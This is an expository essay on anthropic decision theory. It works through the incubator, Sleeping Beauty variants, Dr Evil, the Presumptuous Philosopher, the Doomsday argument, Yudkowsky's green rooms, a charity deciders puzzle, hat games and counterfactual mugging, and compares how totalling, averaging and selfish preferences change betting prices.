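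Armstrong (2011) makes this the main question in *Anthropic Decision Theory III*. "Anthropic" problems are those in which an agent's own existence, or its place among similar agents, seems to be evidence about the world. Anthropic decision theory is a way to find the best decision given what a copy wants, without settling what the copy should believe about the coin.

The test case is the incubator, a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two, in cells that look alike. It then offers each person a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most a person should pay for the ticket?

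### One coin, two prices

Suppose first that the copies want their total winnings to be as large as possible, perhaps because all the money goes to a cause they share. They are identical and face identical offers, so either everyone buys or nobody does. If they buy, one person loses x on heads, and two people gain 1 − x each on tails. The policy of buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = −x/2 + (1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

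which is positive when x is below 2/3.

Now suppose they care about their average winnings. On tails the average gain is 1 − x, however many people receive it, so buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and they buy only below 1/2. At a price of 0.60, copies who value the total buy and expect to gain 0.10, while copies who value the average refuse because they would expect to lose 0.10.

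The copies who buy the ticket and the copies who refuse it both use a probability of 1/2 for tails, and neither group needs a view about which copy it is. They disagree only about whether a gain that two people receive counts twice. An onlooker would probably still take the buyers for thirders and the refusers for halfers, because the two groups' prices exactly match those of causal bettors who think only about their own tickets. Such a thirder values her ticket at 2/3 − x, and such a halfer values it at 1/2 − x. Briggs's bettors had already shown that a bet depends on a probability multiplied by a number of bets. With copies, it also depends on how much the bettor cares about each copy.

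Averaging may seem a strange way to treat money. It makes more sense in Armstrong's example, where Beauty takes her winnings as chocolate and eats it on the spot. A week later, she remembers only one of her tails wakings because of the drug. If she values only the memory of the pleasure, two helpings on tails are worth no more to her than one.

An averager also has to decide whom to include in the average. If she includes ten bystanders and gives them the same weight as the copies, buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/12 on tails and lowers it by x/11 on heads, so she will pay up to about 0.65. With a hundred bystanders she will pay up to 0.66, almost the totaller's price. Halfers who reason as if they were drawn at random from some group of observers have a similar problem, since their probabilities depend on which group they choose.

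### The principles behind the prices

When Beauty can make plans on Sunday, Armstrong derives the price of 2/3 from a principle of temporal consistency. Under this principle, an agent with the same knowledge and preferences at two times never gives up anything of value at the earlier time to change her later decision. Otherwise, someone could sell her a thing today and buy it back on worse terms tomorrow. If a Beauty who values the total were going to refuse the ticket at 0.60 on waking, she would pay on Sunday to prevent it. The principle rules this out, so she must buy the ticket whenever she wakes. The causal halfer also violates the principle, because she would pay for a contract voiding her own bets.

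A reader objected that Beauty's knowledge isn't the same at both times, because when she wakes she no longer knows what day it is. One reply was to reword the principle so that the earlier version would never pay to change the later version's rule for turning information into decisions. Such a rule is a policy, so the reworded principle comes close to assuming the disputed claim that an instance with no contract should follow the policy its earlier self preferred. Someone who thinks agents should act on their present beliefs has little reason to accept the reworded principle.

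In the incubator case, no agent exists beforehand to play the part of Beauty on Sunday, so Armstrong adds an outside-agent principle. If identical agents have the same knowledge and preferences, another copy with the same information would never give up anything of value to change their decisions. This lets us imagine a planner who exists beforehand and reuse the Sunday calculation. Armstrong gives an equivalent version in which the copies decide as if they were one agent controlling all their decisions at once, and says they are "from a certain perspective, literally the same agent". He also admits that some people will find the principle too strong, because it assumes that adding or removing a copy changes nothing.

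Selfish copies don't share preferences, so neither principle applies to them. For their case Armstrong proposes a principle of isomorphic decisions. It tells agents to choose alike in any two cases that match in their possible worlds and probabilities, in the linked decisions open to the agents, and in what each of those decisions is worth to them. Decisions are linked when they must come out the same because the same reasoning produces them, and when the agents' knowing about the link would not break it. (Exact copies meet this condition easily, but near-copies may not.)

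Under the theory, an agent finds all the decisions linked to its own and chooses as if it controlled every one of them, using the ordinary probabilities of heads and tails. A causal reasoner may object that this brings in evidential decision theory under another name. Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal reasoner, would want others to follow the rule, and that selfish copies can think of it as a deal that benefits all of them. That explains why a selfish copy would want everyone to accept the deal, but it is less clear why the copy should keep its own side if nobody can enforce it.

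### What is a selfish copy's ticket worth?

Armstrong first argued that selfish copies should pay up to 1/2. A selfish copy that buys loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. On tails the other copy also buys, but a selfish copy doesn't care about the other's gain. These are the averager's payoffs, so by the principle of isomorphic decisions, selfish copies should behave like averagers.

Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, tested this with a variation. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates only one person and puts her in Room 1. A selfish copy learns that she is in Room 1 and is offered a ticket that pays 1 on heads. By the same reasoning, she should value it at 1/2. But before she knew her room, she would have agreed to pay up to 2/3 for the ticket if she turned out to be in Room 1. At a price of x, she would gain 1 − x on heads, when she would certainly be in Room 1.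 On tails she would have only an even chance of being there and losing x. The offer was therefore worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x, which is positive when x is below 2/3.

This change can lead her to accept bets on which she can lose money but never gain any. Suppose a dealer buys a tails ticket from her for 0.50 before she learns her room, and then buys a heads ticket for 0.50 if she turns out to be in Room 1. If she is in Room 1, she breaks even, because she receives 1 for the two tickets and pays 1 on the winning one. If she is in Room 2, she has sold only the tails ticket and loses 0.50. Armstrong argues that telling a selfish copy where she is changes what she wants as well as what she knows. Learning that she is in Room 1 makes her care only about the person there, whereas before she cared equally about the people in both rooms on tails, since she could have been either of them.

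### The gnomes

*Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, by Beluga, argues that selfish copies should pay up to 2/3. In its thought experiment, each of the two cells already contains a gnome before the machine tosses the coin. Neither gnome knows which cell it is in. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises them about the ticket.

A gnome sees four equally likely situations, because it can be in either cell and the coin can land either way. In one of them, the coin has landed heads and its cell stays empty. A person appears in the other three, two of which are tails. So a gnome that sees a person should give tails a probability of 2/3, by ordinary updating, since the gnome was there all along and its existence never depended on the coin. Judged before the toss, the advice to buy is worth

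1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

which is positive below 2/3. The selfish person has the same interests as the gnome and no extra information, so it is hard to see why she shouldn't take its advice.

If this argument worked for everyone, it would justify too high a price. A gnome whose person values the total might reason that tails has probability 2/3 and that two people gain on tails, so the ticket is worth 1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x), and would then advise paying up to 4/5. This repeats the evidential thirder's double counting. At a price of 0.75, the gnome expects to gain about 0.08, but a policy of buying at that price loses 0.125 on average.

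Beluga argues that a gnome serving such people can care about them all before the toss, even if its own cell will stay empty. In that case the person in the other cell buys a losing ticket, and the gnome should count that loss, which gives 1 − 3x/2 and returns the price to 2/3. A gnome serving selfish people has nobody to care about if its cell is empty, so it is correct to count zero for that case. The same mistake occurs in a puzzle about charity in which nobody's existence is in doubt.

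A commenter called lackofcheese refined the argument by specifying what each kind of person values in every possible world, including worlds where that person doesn't exist. On this accounting, 4/5 is the right price for someone who cares about everyone's total winnings, but only in worlds where she exists. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* finds no principled objection to counting both a world's higher probability and the extra linked decisions within it. It adds that the same person may consistently prefer, before learning anything about her position, to commit to refusing combinations of bets that are sure to lose. This view is coherent, but anyone who holds it must give up the idea that instances should carry out the plan they would have made.

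### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong accepted the refined argument and noticed that it works without gnomes. He calls the two people who might exist Jack and Roger. On heads, there is an even chance that the machine creates Roger instead of Jack, and Jack is indifferent to that case because he cares only about himself. His calculation is the same as the gnome's, so he pays up to 2/3.

But the original copies were exactly alike, and "Jack" and "Roger" may be only labels. A selfish person could say she sees no difference between a heads world that contains her and one that contains a perfect copy of her instead. We probably wouldn't treat a friend differently if we learned that he was a perfect copy and the original had never existed. Someone who thinks this way counts the loss of x in every heads world, so she pays at most 1/2.

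Armstrong concludes that arguing about which of the two accounts is really selfish is pointless. In ordinary life a person has one future, and both accounts agree about whose welfare counts. They differ only when there are copies, a situation our idea of selfishness never had to cover. He relates the accounts to two familiar theories of personal identity, one based on physical continuity and the other on psychological continuity.

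| What the copy cares about | Buys below |
|---|---|
| Everyone's total winnings | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average winnings | 1/2 |
| Its own winnings, and nothing in worlds without it | 2/3 |
| Its own winnings, or those of an identical copy that exists in its place | 1/2 |
| Everyone's total winnings, but only in worlds with it | 4/5 |

All five use the same probability for the coin. It seems right that the word "selfish" doesn't determine the price, but the selfish copy who pays 1/2 is still in an awkward position. She knows that she is either Jack or Roger. If she learned that she was Jack, she would value the ticket at 2/3, because Jack always exists on tails but only half the time on heads. The same is true if she learned she was Roger. So she refuses to pay 0.60 now, although she knows she would be willing to after learning her name, whichever it was. Armstrong answers that she should keep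 acting on the linked decision after she learns her name, and that similar puzzles arise for the other kind of selfishness. His reply keeps her consistent, but it means she must keep refusing a ticket that looks good to her whichever person she is.

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes several ways to design a selfish artificial agent. Its goals could depend on its own perceptions, or its creator could build in fixed goals about the world that include a detailed description of the agent. If an agent of the second kind is copied and the description fits both copies equally well, each might care about both. An agent whose goals depend on its own perceptions would not have this reason to care about its copy.

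### With a predecessor and without one

If a selfish person knows that a machine may copy her tomorrow, and she regards each successor as her own future and adds up their gains, she will want them to buy the ticket at any price below 2/3. She may also have a strong reason to bind them. Suppose each copy can give up 1 so that the other receives 3. Today she wants both to do it, because each would end up 2 better off. But once the copies exist, a selfish copy who reasons causally will keep her 1, since giving it up would help only the other. Armstrong observes that a selfish causal reasoner who expects to be copied would therefore want her successors to have different selfish values from her own. She could get the same result through precommitment, or by having them choose as if they controlled each other.

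In the incubator, nobody was around before the coin toss to make such plans. Beluga considers it meaningless to ask what price one should have committed to in advance, because whether one exists depends on the coin. Beluga instead imagines a benevolent creator who programs a maximum price into the people before the toss. If the people all value the total, the creator shares their goal and sets the maximum at 2/3, and if they all value the average, it sets the maximum at 1/2. But selfish people have no common goal for the creator to share.

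A kind creator who wishes each of them well would still have to decide whether helping two people on tails is worth twice as much as helping one person on heads, which is again the choice between totals and averages. When there is a real predecessor, her attitude to her successors can settle this. In the incubator, the planner is imaginary, so the supposed commitment only reflects whatever values we gave the planner.

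### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a case without a coin in which a selfish agent's plan conflicts with his later choice. Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is having exactly the same experiences and reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

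Before the message arrives, Dr Evil is certain who he is and does not care about any duplicates. Suppose destroying the Earth is worth 10 to him, surrendering is worth 0, and torture is worth −100. A policy of never surrendering is then worth 10 to him, so he would willingly disable his surrender controls in advance.

After reading the message, he can't be sure that he is Dr Evil. Both men remember growing up as an evil mastermind, but only one of them did. Elga argues that he should give each possibility probability 1/2. Refusing now has an expected value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 100 = −45, so he should surrender. The real Dr Evil reasons the same way and gives up his plan, even though he was never going to be tortured.

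Dr Evil is as selfish as before and hasn't learned that his plan would fail, but he no longer knows which of two men he is. If he had wanted the man on the moon to succeed, whether or not he was that man, both men would refuse to surrender, and Dup would endure the torture for someone else's plan. If his earlier self had cared about both men equally, the policy of refusing would have been worth 10 − 100 = −90, so he would have planned to surrender from the start. The plan and the choice conflict because the earlier Dr Evil cared only about one successor, while each man who reads the message cares only about himself.

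Elga supports the even split with a case about a man named Al. Researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate Al whatever the result. When he wakes, Elga makes three claims about his beliefs:

1. His confidence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

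The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". So on tails he is equally likely to be either man, and with the first claim the same follows for heads.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a version in which the researchers let only one man wake, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Al knew that someone would wake in this state of mind either way, so he seems to learn nothing about the coin, and his confidence in heads should stay at 10%. But it stays there only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga wants to prove. If he had started out 90% confident of being Al, "heads and Al" would have had probability 0.1 × 0.9, and "tails and duplicate" 0.9 × 0.1. These are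 equal, so ruling out the other combinations would raise his confidence in heads to 50%.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga makes the same kind of mistake that leads game show contestants to stay with their first door. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles tend to give incoherent results in paradoxical situations and usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone can be unsure which man he is without assigning a probability of exactly 1/2 to each possibility.

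With the payoffs above, Dr Evil should surrender whenever he is more than 1/11 confident that he is Dup, so his confidence doesn't have to be exactly one half. To keep his plan, he would have to remain at least 10/11 (about 91%) sure that he is Dr Evil while knowing that another man is having exactly the same thoughts.

Elga is uneasy about the conclusion for a different reason. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that it would torture for not surrendering, and Dr Evil with millions more. The fate of the Earth would then depend on who could build the most brains, which seems wrong. The number of brains would make no difference if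 Dr Evil cared only about the man on the moon and fixed his policy before the message, but that policy would be to refuse, leaving the Earth in danger.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Thirder reasoning favours worlds with more people in one's position, and Bostrom devised a case to make this look absurd. *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* quotes the original version, in which physicists have narrowed their search to two theories. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on one theory and a trillion trillion trillion on the other. The physicists are about to test the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is a trillion times as likely.

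Armstrong points out that the philosopher's bets depend on how many philosophers like him there are. If each universe contained exactly one, he would have no reason to favour either. So suppose the small universe has one such philosopher and the large one has N, where N is a trillion. All of them consider a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the universe is large. If they value their total winnings, buying is worth

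1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × N(1 − x),

which is positive up to N/(N + 1). They will therefore bet at odds of a trillion to one. But they still think the two theories are equally likely. They accept these odds because, if the large theory is true, a trillion people win the bet, and the total counts every one of them. Armstrong considers this no stranger than the usual consequences of maximising expected value when the stakes are enormous.

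Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, since he gets only one payment in either universe. Given the gnomes argument, however, this holds only for a philosopher who would care equally about whichever copy existed in his place. If he doesn't care about worlds where he doesn't exist, his expected gain from paying x for the bet is half of [1/N × (−x) + (1 − x)], so he too will pay up to N/(N + 1). Beluga accepts that selfish agents will bet at such extreme odds, but doesn't think this is a very strong objection.

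The philosopher also has to decide what to tell the physicists, who want to know which theory is true and can't learn that from his willingness to bet. Anthropic decision theory leaves the two theories equally likely until the experiment. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that beliefs of this kind may rest on basic principles about evidence and need no support from betting. If so, a thirder can agree with Armstrong about every bet the altruists make and still think the philosopher's existence is evidence for the larger universe.

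### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 2 trillion, and the two totals seem equally likely. About 100 billion people have already been born. If you reason as if you were drawn at random from all humans who will ever live, you are ten times as likely to be near the 100 billionth if the total is 200 billion. Your confidence that humanity will reach the larger total then falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Thirder reasoning cancels this shift, because it treats the larger total as ten times as likely as the smaller one before you consider your place in the birth order.

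Armstrong looks for decisions that would match the argument. Consider someone who values the average welfare of all humans and can buy a ticket that pays 1 if humanity survives. If it does, there will be ten times as many people, so the payment raises the average by only a tenth as much. Compared with a payment of 1 for certain, the ticket is worth

(1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 1/11.

She thinks humanity has an even chance of survival but regards money as less useful in a crowded world. She would therefore pay at most 1/11 for the ticket on survival, though she would pay up to 1/2 for a similar ticket on an unrelated coin toss. Someone who assumed she valued the total would wrongly conclude that she gave humanity a 9% chance, the figure in the Doomsday argument.

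Armstrong's *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, an earlier post from 2015, reached a similar conclusion by considering whether to save a resource. Each generation can use up the resource or leave it to the next, to whom it is worth r times as much. Humanity survives to the next generation with probability p, in which case the number of people who have ever lived is multiplied by q. (The post calls p the chance of extinction, but p is the chance of survival in its formulas.) Someone who values the total saves the resource when pr is greater than 1, while someone who values the average and looks only one generation ahead saves it when pr is greater than q. With p = 0.4, r = 3 and q = 2, the totaller saves and the averager consumes. The averager seems more afraid of the future, but this difference doesn't depend on copies or linked decisions. When Armstrong links decisions across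 generations, the averager may discount the future either more or less than before.

Katja Grace developed a separate Doomsday argument based on thirder reasoning. Something seems to stop life from filling the universe. If this filter comes late in a civilisation's history, there should be many civilisations at our stage. Thirders favour worlds with many observers like us, so they should expect the filter to be still ahead of us.

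Armstrong turns this into a choice about insurance. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be early or late, and a late filter destroys a civilisation with probability f. A civilisation can pay C to escape it, and survival is worth B. If it cares only about itself, it should pay when C is below fB/2. If it instead values the total welfare of all civilisations, and its decision is linked to theirs, the number of civilisations matters. If the filter is early, the civilisation is alone and wastes C. If the filter is late and there are nine civilisations at its stage, all nine pay and benefit. Since the two cases are equally likely, it should pay when 9fB is greater than 10C, or C is below 0.9fB. This is the same limit as for a civilisation that cares only about itself and is 90% sure that the filter lies ahead, even though this one gives that only an even chance.

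## Should an instance act on evidence that other instances lack?

The copies in the incubator all see the same thing, so none of them has evidence that the others lack. But copies can wake to different surroundings. If only the copies who see a certain colour decide, seeing that colour gives each of them evidence about the coin, which can lead them to reject a plan they would all have approved beforehand.

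### Green rooms and red rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a case in 2009. Someone makes twenty copies of you, and a coin toss fixes the colours of their rooms. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. The experimenter offers to give 1 to each copy in a green room and take 3 from each copy in a red room, and does so only if every copy in a green room says yes. You care equally about all your copies. (Yudkowsky's coin is really a binary digit of pi that you don't know, but the sums are the same.)

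Saying yes yields 18 − 6 = 12 on heads and 2 − 54 = −52 on tails. Before the coin is tossed, the expected value of this policy is 1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −20, so you want your copies to refuse. But a copy who wakes in a green room can reason that 18 of the 20 copies see green on heads and only 2 on tails. She becomes 90% confident of heads, so she expects saying yes to yield 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = 5.6, and she says yes.

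The conflict remains if the copies care only about paperclips, and saying yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The policy of saying yes is then worth −1 paperclip in advance but seems to be worth 0.6 to a copy who sees green. So the conflict doesn't depend on adding up the gains of a varying number of copies, although Yudkowsky at first suspected that it did.

The 90% figure could still be the mistake. Some halfers would say that a copy in a green room learns only that at least one copy sees green, which was already certain. They would keep their confidence in heads at 1/2 and refuse.

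### Ten people and a charity

A commenter called Psy-Kosh showed that the puzzle doesn't need copies. In the best-known version, ten ordinary people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random to be a decider, and on tails, nine. Each decider learns that she is one, but not how many others there are, and answers "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives:

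| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All "yea" | 100 | 1,000 |
| All "nay" | 700 | 700 |
| Mixed | cannot happen | 0 |

If the ten could meet beforehand, they would agree on "nay", which is worth 700, while "yea" is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000 = 550. Assigning different answers to different people doesn't help, because the nine deciders would usually disagree if the coin landed tails.

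Suppose you learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so you should be 90% confident of tails. If all the deciders say "yea", you expect a gift of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910, which is more than 700.

Halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree about this case. All ten people existed before the toss and each had an even chance of becoming a decider, so learning that you are one is ordinary evidence, like a medical test result. A solution therefore can't depend on a special view about copies or memory loss.

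"Yea" brings in 910 when averaged over deciders and 550 when averaged over runs, much as the absentminded driver's trip was worth 1.6 at an intersection but 4/3 in the bar. Any one participant is a decider in half of all runs, and in those runs "yea" brings in 910 on average. In the other half, others decide, the coin has probably landed heads, and "yea" brings in an average of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. The average over all runs is therefore (910 + 190) / 2 = 550.

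### Refusing to update

Agents can choose badly by ignoring this kind of evidence as well as by using it, although Yudkowsky's puzzle seems to suggest that they would want their later selves to ignore it. In that puzzle, a decider who keeps her probability of tails at 1/2 and assumes that all deciders answer alike calculates expected values of 550 for "yea" and 700 for "nay", so she says "nay".

Suppose each decider's "yea" separately adds 100 to the gift on tails and subtracts 300 on heads. A policy of saying "yea" is worth 1/2 × 900 − 1/2 × 300 = 300. A decider who updates and considers only the effect of her own answer expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so she says "yea". If she had kept the probability of tails at 1/2, she would have expected 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 300 = −100 and said "nay". She could avoid this mistake by also counting the other deciders' answers, but she would then be evaluating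 the whole policy.

Wei Dai gave a simpler example in the discussion of Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011). Someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed, and tells one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", a ticket that pays 1 on heads seems to be worth 0.99 to you. Someone who refused to update would pay only 0.50. Armstrong replied that one can get 0.99 without changing the probability of heads. If everyone who hears "heads" buys at a price of x, then 99 people gain 1 − x on heads and one person loses x on tails, so the expected total gain is positive whenever x is below 0.99. A planner who keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 can therefore still want each person to act on what they hear.

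Someone may still have epistemic grounds for rejecting the 90% in the green-room case, as *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts, but such grounds are hard to find in the charity case.

### Dividing the responsibility

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy could update but take only a share of the responsibility for the result. In the charity case, a decider is one of nine on tails and the only one on heads. She then values the two answers at

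- "yea": 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110;
- "nay": 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140.

In the green-room case, saying yes becomes worth 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −2. Both verdicts now match the plan.

This is because updating multiplies the weight of each coin result by the number of deciders it produces, and sharing the responsibility divides by the same number. The two cancel, leaving the original expected values divided by the average number of deciders. The charity has five deciders on average, so 550 and 700 become 110 and 140. There are ten green rooms on average, so −20 becomes −2.

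But this is a strange account of what one decider does. If the other eight say "yea" on tails, a single "nay" costs the charity the whole 1,000 rather than a ninth of it. The shares would be accurate if each decider controlled her own ninth of the gift. But that game would be additive, so an ordinary causal calculation would already give 110 and 140 without a special principle about responsibility.

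Sharing is also wrong if the money goes to the deciders. A reader of Armstrong's post called Manfred imagined selfish deciders who each receive the amount that the charity would have received. Before the toss, "yea" is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × 100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × 1,000 = 455 to each participant, and "nay" is worth 350. Once she learns that she is a decider, these become 910 and 700, exactly twice as much. The plan and the later calculation both favour "yea", because on tails nine people really do receive 1,000 each. (In the terms of anthropic decision theory, what changes the answer is whose gains count.)

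### Two stable answers

So far each decider has assumed that the others will answer as she does. A causal reasoner instead takes the others' answers as given. With her confidence in tails at 90%, she expects the following gifts:

| The other deciders, if any, say | She says "yea" | She says "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "yea" | 910 | 70 |
| "nay" | 10 | 700 |

The low figures come from the rule that disagreement yields nothing, so an answer that differs from the one the others would give can pay only on heads. If she expects the others to say "nay", she should say "nay" too, even though she has updated. This fits the result that no instance gains by being the only one to depart from a best policy. "Yea" is stable in the same way, although it is worth 150 less before the coin is tossed.

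Suppose she is sure the others will all give the same answer but thinks "yea" and "nay" equally likely. Then "yea" is worth 460 to her and "nay" 385, so she picks "yea", which is the worse policy. She should say "yea" whenever she is more than about 45% confident that the others will. If she instead thinks that each of them tosses a fair coin, "nay" is better, at about 72 against 14. In a third stable policy, everyone says "yea" with probability 0.71. This is worth only about 160, less than any other policy that all ten could share.

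The green rooms differ because any copy in one can veto the deal. A copy's yes matters only if all the others in green rooms say yes, and there are 17 others on heads but only one on tails. If she is 90% confident of heads and each of the others says yes with probability p, her yes is worth 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p. This is positive only when p is above about 0.955. She should refuse if she thinks the others are less reliable than that, because her answer is then much more likely to matter on tails.

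### Juries and expeditions

Jurors are in a similar position, since a juror's vote matters only when the other votes leave the result open. The Condorcet jury theorem states conditions under which a majority is more likely than any single member to choose the better of two options. Most proofs assume that each person votes according to her own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that in their model it isn't rational for everyone to vote this way, even when they all want the same result.

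Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, describe an expedition looking for okapis, which are hard to spot but unmistakable when seen. Each member searches alone and then votes on whether there are okapis in the area, and a majority for yes releases money for a study. Suppose you saw nothing. Your vote matters only if the others are evenly split, in which case many of them probably saw an okapi, so you should vote yes. But if everyone reasons this way, they will all vote yes even if nobody has seen one. The solution is for those who saw nothing to vote yes with a certain probability.

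McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that when voters share a goal, none of them can improve the expected result by departing alone from the best policy that all of them could follow. So if voting on one's own evidence does well, some equilibrium does at least as well, though people may have to vote differently in it.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that a shared policy need only be better than very similar policies for this to hold. The reason is the same as for a forgetful agent's repeated visits. If one member could help the team by switching to some act, the team would also gain if every member became very slightly more likely to choose it. The proof covers the charity case because the organiser picks deciders at random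 and all ten people choose their plans from the same position.

The guarantee doesn't cover several agents changing their behaviour together. In Emmons and colleagues' example, two identical taxis must choose between a group going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both must follow the same rule, they do best by each tossing a coin, for an average payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, but they would get 2 if they agreed who goes where. In the researchers' randomly generated games, the best shared policy they found involved chance in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. Apart from special cases with ties, a small joint change can improve any such policy.

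### Three ways to treat the other players

Bovens and Rabinowicz use a betting game with coloured hats to work out how much a team loses when its members ignore one another. Three players with a common purse each receive a black or white hat, chosen by a fair coin. Each sees the other two hats but not her own. A bookmaker then offers 8/3 for a ticket that pays him 4 if the hats are not all the same colour. He buys from at most one of the players who volunteer to sell.

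A player who sees two matching hats thinks it equally likely that her own matches them. Selling the ticket then seems worth 1/2 × 8/3 − 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3. But three times in four the hats are mixed, and exactly one player sees a matching pair. If her policy is to volunteer, she sells the ticket and the group loses. All three see a matching pair only when the hats are all the same, and then the group still sells only one ticket. This is how the options compare before the players see any hats:

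| What players do on seeing a matching pair | Average result for the group |
|---|---|
| Everyone volunteers | −0.33 |
| Each volunteers with probability 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Only one player, named in advance, volunteers | 0.33 |

Players in the first row ignore the other players, those in the second predict what the others will do, and those in the third control it. Suppose that before anyone sees the hats, the bookmaker also sells the group the same ticket for 3, which is a fair price at that point. The players in the first row are then certain to lose 1/3, although they have made no mistake about probability.

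The players still need their private evidence. A puzzle of Todd Ebert's, which Bovens and Rabinowicz describe in *Bets on Hats* (2011), inspired the bet. Each of the three players may guess the colour of her own hat or stay silent, and the group wins if at least one guess is right and none is wrong. The best rule is to guess the opposite colour if you see two matching hats, and otherwise to stay silent. Each guess has only an even chance of being right, so a player who considered only her own accuracy would see no merit in the rule, but the group wins three times in four. In six of the eight possible combinations of hats, exactly one player guesses and she is right, while in the other two all three players guess wrong.

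### Reasoning as a team

In team reasoning, each member asks which policy would be best for the group and then does her part in it. A decider who reasons this way can stay 90% confident of tails and still say "nay", because that policy brings in 700 and the policy of saying "yea" brings in 550. The group has learned nothing about the coin, since it was certain from the start that somebody would find out she was a decider.

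Bovens and Rabinowicz discuss a principle that would rule out this difference between a group and its members. Under their Group-Reflection Principle, your current probability for a claim should be at most k on the supposition that some member of your group will later give it a probability of at most k. They find the unrestricted principle very counterintuitive, and the charity case shows why. Before the toss, all ten people know that someone will soon give heads a probability of only 10%, however the coin lands. If they all had to defer to that person, they would have to expect tails from a coin they know to be fair.

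The team's answer would change if the deciders could talk to each other. A decider who found herself alone would say "nay", and nine deciders who found each other would say "yea". The charity would then receive 1/2 × 700 + 1/2 × 1,000 = 850 on average.

### Deciding alone

McLennan's theorem is of limited help to a decider who cannot consult anyone. It shows that "nay" is the right answer if she expects the others to say "nay", but not that she should expect this. If the ten agreed on "nay" beforehand, she has an excellent reason to expect it. Without an agreement, she might still expect it because all ten can work out which policy is better, but this depends on how the others reason. If she has good evidence that the others will say "yea", she should say "yea" too.

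Team reasoning tells her which policy to choose, but only if she accepts that the runs in which she isn't a decider should still count. She knows that she is in one of the other runs, and "yea" does better in those. (The same doubt arises about updateless choice, where an agent follows an earlier plan after learning that it won't pay.)

Suppose only one participant has a switch that sets every decider's answer, and it works only when she is a decider herself. Unless she uses it, everyone says "nay". If she sets it to "yea" whenever she can, the charity receives an average of 910 in the half of runs where she is a decider and 700 in the other half, or 805 overall. The charity would receive only 700 if she never used the switch, so she is right to act on her evidence. If all ten participants have such a switch and use it in the same way, every run ends in "yea" and the average falls to 550.

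## Should you keep a commitment you would have made but never did?

A decider who says "nay" follows a plan for the sake of runs she knows she isn't in, but the other deciders complicate her case. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case with only one person, whose policy costs her money if a coin lands one way and earns her money if it lands the other.

Omega is an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies. It tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your answer affects nothing else.

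| Policy | Tails | Heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if Omega asks | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you had known about the game in time, you could have signed a contract that fined you 1,000 for refusing. But you first hear of it after the coin has landed tails. Paying now makes you 100 poorer and nobody richer. (Nesov stipulates that the coin was practically certain to land tails in every branch, so you can't suppose that a successor elsewhere collects the 10,000.)

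Unlike Beauty or the absentminded driver, you seem to know where you are, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. The only question is whether you still have any reason to follow a policy that was best by your earlier beliefs.

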